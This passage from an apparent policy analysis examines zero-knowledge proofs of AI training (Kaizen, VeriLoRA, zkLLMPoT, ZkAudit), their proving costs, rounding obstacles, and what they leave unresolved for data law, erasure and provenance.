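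The inspector's part is quick, but the developer has to work through every term, using arithmetic that AI chips are poorly suited to. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the hidden values totalled about 2.9 terabytes. They fitted on a single chip only because the program processed one layer at a time.

Published systems have still progressed quickly to larger models. In 2024 a system called Kaizen proved complete training steps for an image classifier with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA now handles language models of up to 13 billion weights, but it proves only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers adapters and ties each proof to a record of where the data came from. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves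 how well a finished model predicts text that the auditor has chosen.

| System | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter fine-tuning | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
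| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the steps themselves. The zkLLMPoT times are totals from separate tests of the model's main operations.

These figures don't apply directly to training a large model. The fastest fine-tuning proof used 2,048 tokens. If that was all the text in a step, and proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, a batch of 4 million tokens would take about nine hours on the same machine and a segment of 100 steps about 38 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* credits the adapter with making the problem about ten times smaller, so a segment that updated all the weights might take a year. A large developer could probably spread the work over hundreds of machines, which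 would make proving a few segments per run expensive but plausible.

Rounding is another obstacle. The proofs use whole numbers or fixed decimals, while ordinary training uses floating-point numbers and rounds at every step. Cankaya considers reproducing that rounding exactly inside a proof an unsolved problem, and partly for this reason keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to the audit computers. Until it is solved, the developer would have to train in arithmetic that suits the proof or accept a proof about a slightly different calculation.

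zkLLMPoT avoids most of these costs, and it also avoids nearly all the legal conflicts, because it never touches the training data. But it can't show which data or steps produced the model, so it does not replace a replay. It could also help rightsholders. An auditor can submit a chapter of a novel and learn how well the model predicts it, and an unusually good score suggests that the model trained on that chapter.

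A proof might also cover content rules. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed dataset. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation they choose, which could be a scan for forbidden material. Proving a simple search would take fairly little computation, but proving that an AI model had read the data would take much more. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a segment of 400 million tokens would take one chip about five years, or a thousand chips about two days.

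### What a perfect proof would leave

If these overheads fell to zero, the inspector would learn only that the declared data produced the declared weights, so the conflicts over data minimisation and deemed export would disappear. Handing over the data would then be hard to justify as necessary under European law.

The developer would still need the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to a simpler kind of model, defines a sound proof of training as one that only a party who "knows" the dataset can produce. A developer that has deleted a document can no longer prove the step that used it. It could instead prove each step during training and discard the batch right after. Later erasure requests would then not interfere with the inspection, as they could with any form of replay. But proving every step takes far more computation than proving a sample, and if the inspector draws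 the sample after training, the developer has to keep the batches until then.

Making the proof also uses the data, so it would raise the same questions about personal data, copying and licence terms as replaying the data in place. A Chinese developer might still need approval to give the proof to a foreign agency.

A proof also cannot show where the data came from beyond what the developer recorded, because a pirated book produces the same tokens as a purchased one. If the developer fails to supply a valid proof, the inspector cannot tell from the failure whether the cause was fraud, a software fault or a page that someone had asked the developer to erase. Somebody may have to look at the data to find out.
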